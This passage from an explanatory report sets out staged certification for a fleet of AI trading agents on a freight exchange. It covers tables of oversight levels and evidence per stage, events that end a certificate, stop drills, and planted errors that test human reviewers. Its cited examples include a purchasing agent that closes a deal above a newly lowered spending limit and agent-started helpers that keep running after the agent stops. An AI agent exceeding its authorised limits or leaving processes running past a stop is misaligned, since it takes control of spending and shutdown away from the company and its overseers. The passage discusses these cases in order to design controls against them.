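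| Agents | Human oversight | Evidence needed to enter the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Staff approve every deal | Tests of all the agent types together in a closed copy of the exchange, and a drill that stops them all |
| 100 | Staff approve large deals and review the rest the same day | Low enough predicted feedback, and reviewers who catch errors planted among the deals |
| 200 | Staff approve large deals and review a sample | The same checks at the higher workload, and a model update tried on a few agents first |
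| 350 | As at 200 | Worst-case feedback for 500 agents below 0.6, and a busy holiday period without a breach |
| 500 | As at 200 | Feedback at 350 within the predicted range, no unexplained rise in margins, and a stop drill at the busiest hour |

The planted errors, which Reid and colleagues recommend, test the human reviewers. If reviewers catch 19 of 20 errors with 50 agents but only 12 of 20 with 100, they are approving deals faster than they can judge them. The exchange then has to hire more reviewers or slow the agents down before it admits more agents.

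Each stage also has to run for enough fleet-hours, not just enough agent-hours. Only the exchange can enforce a limit on the number of agents, because the limit applies to the total across companies. The proposed US drone rules don't cap that total.

### Events that end or reopen a certificate

A certificate applies to the fleet that the certifier tested, so it has to list the changes that would make the test results out of date.

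| Event | Why the evidence may no longer apply | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| Growth past the tested number | Load and feedback increase | Refuse the extra agents and keep the certificate for the tested number |
| A new type of agent | Nobody has tested it with the others | Admit a few under supervision and repeat the joint tests |
| A model update that reaches many agents | It can introduce a common fault or strengthen reactions | Keep most agents on the old version until a trial group passes |
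| A changed shared service | The limits assumed its old capacity and behaviour | Lower the limits until new tests support the old ones |
| An incident | It may disprove a claim in the safety case | Suspend the affected work, investigate and return to an earlier stage |

For some of these events, reducing the fleet is enough. Suppose an update strengthens the freight agents' reactions by a quarter. With 500 agents, *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.625, above the ceiling of 0.6. With 480 agents, *g* is exactly 0.6, so the certifier could allow slightly fewer than 480 while it investigates.

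Changes to shared services are easy to miss because another company may make them without notice. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that among the servers through which agents reach many of their tools, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. Coding agents wrote most of the servers with these signs. On an open network, nobody may be responsible for reviewing or withdrawing a faulty tool. A certificate should therefore name the version of each relevant tool, and the platform should block other versions.

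An operator that would lose its certificate for reporting an incident has a reason to hide it. Certification rules could encourage reporting by responding to a promptly reported near miss with only a review and a temporary limit, while ending the certificate of an operator that hides an incident.

Slow changes may not trigger any item on the list. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests alongside a handful of rivals and, six months later, competes with dozens that have adapted to one another. The EU's Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but Nugteren notes that this treats change as a series of separate events, whereas some agents adapt continuously. A certificate therefore also needs an expiry date and regular measurements to compare with the original test results.

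When a certificate ends, the change must also take effect for agents in the middle of a task. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company cuts its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a multi-day negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The freight exchange can avoid this by checking the certificate before every binding deal. It must also stop any helpers that an agent has started, because they can keep running after the agent stops.

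Ending the certificate for all 500 freight agents at midnight could itself cause hundreds of half-finished deals to fail together. The exchange should allow a short time for closing actions, as the travel company does when it stops its rebooking agents. The certifier can include this in the stop drills at each stage, so the exchange knows how many deals its staff will have to finish by hand.
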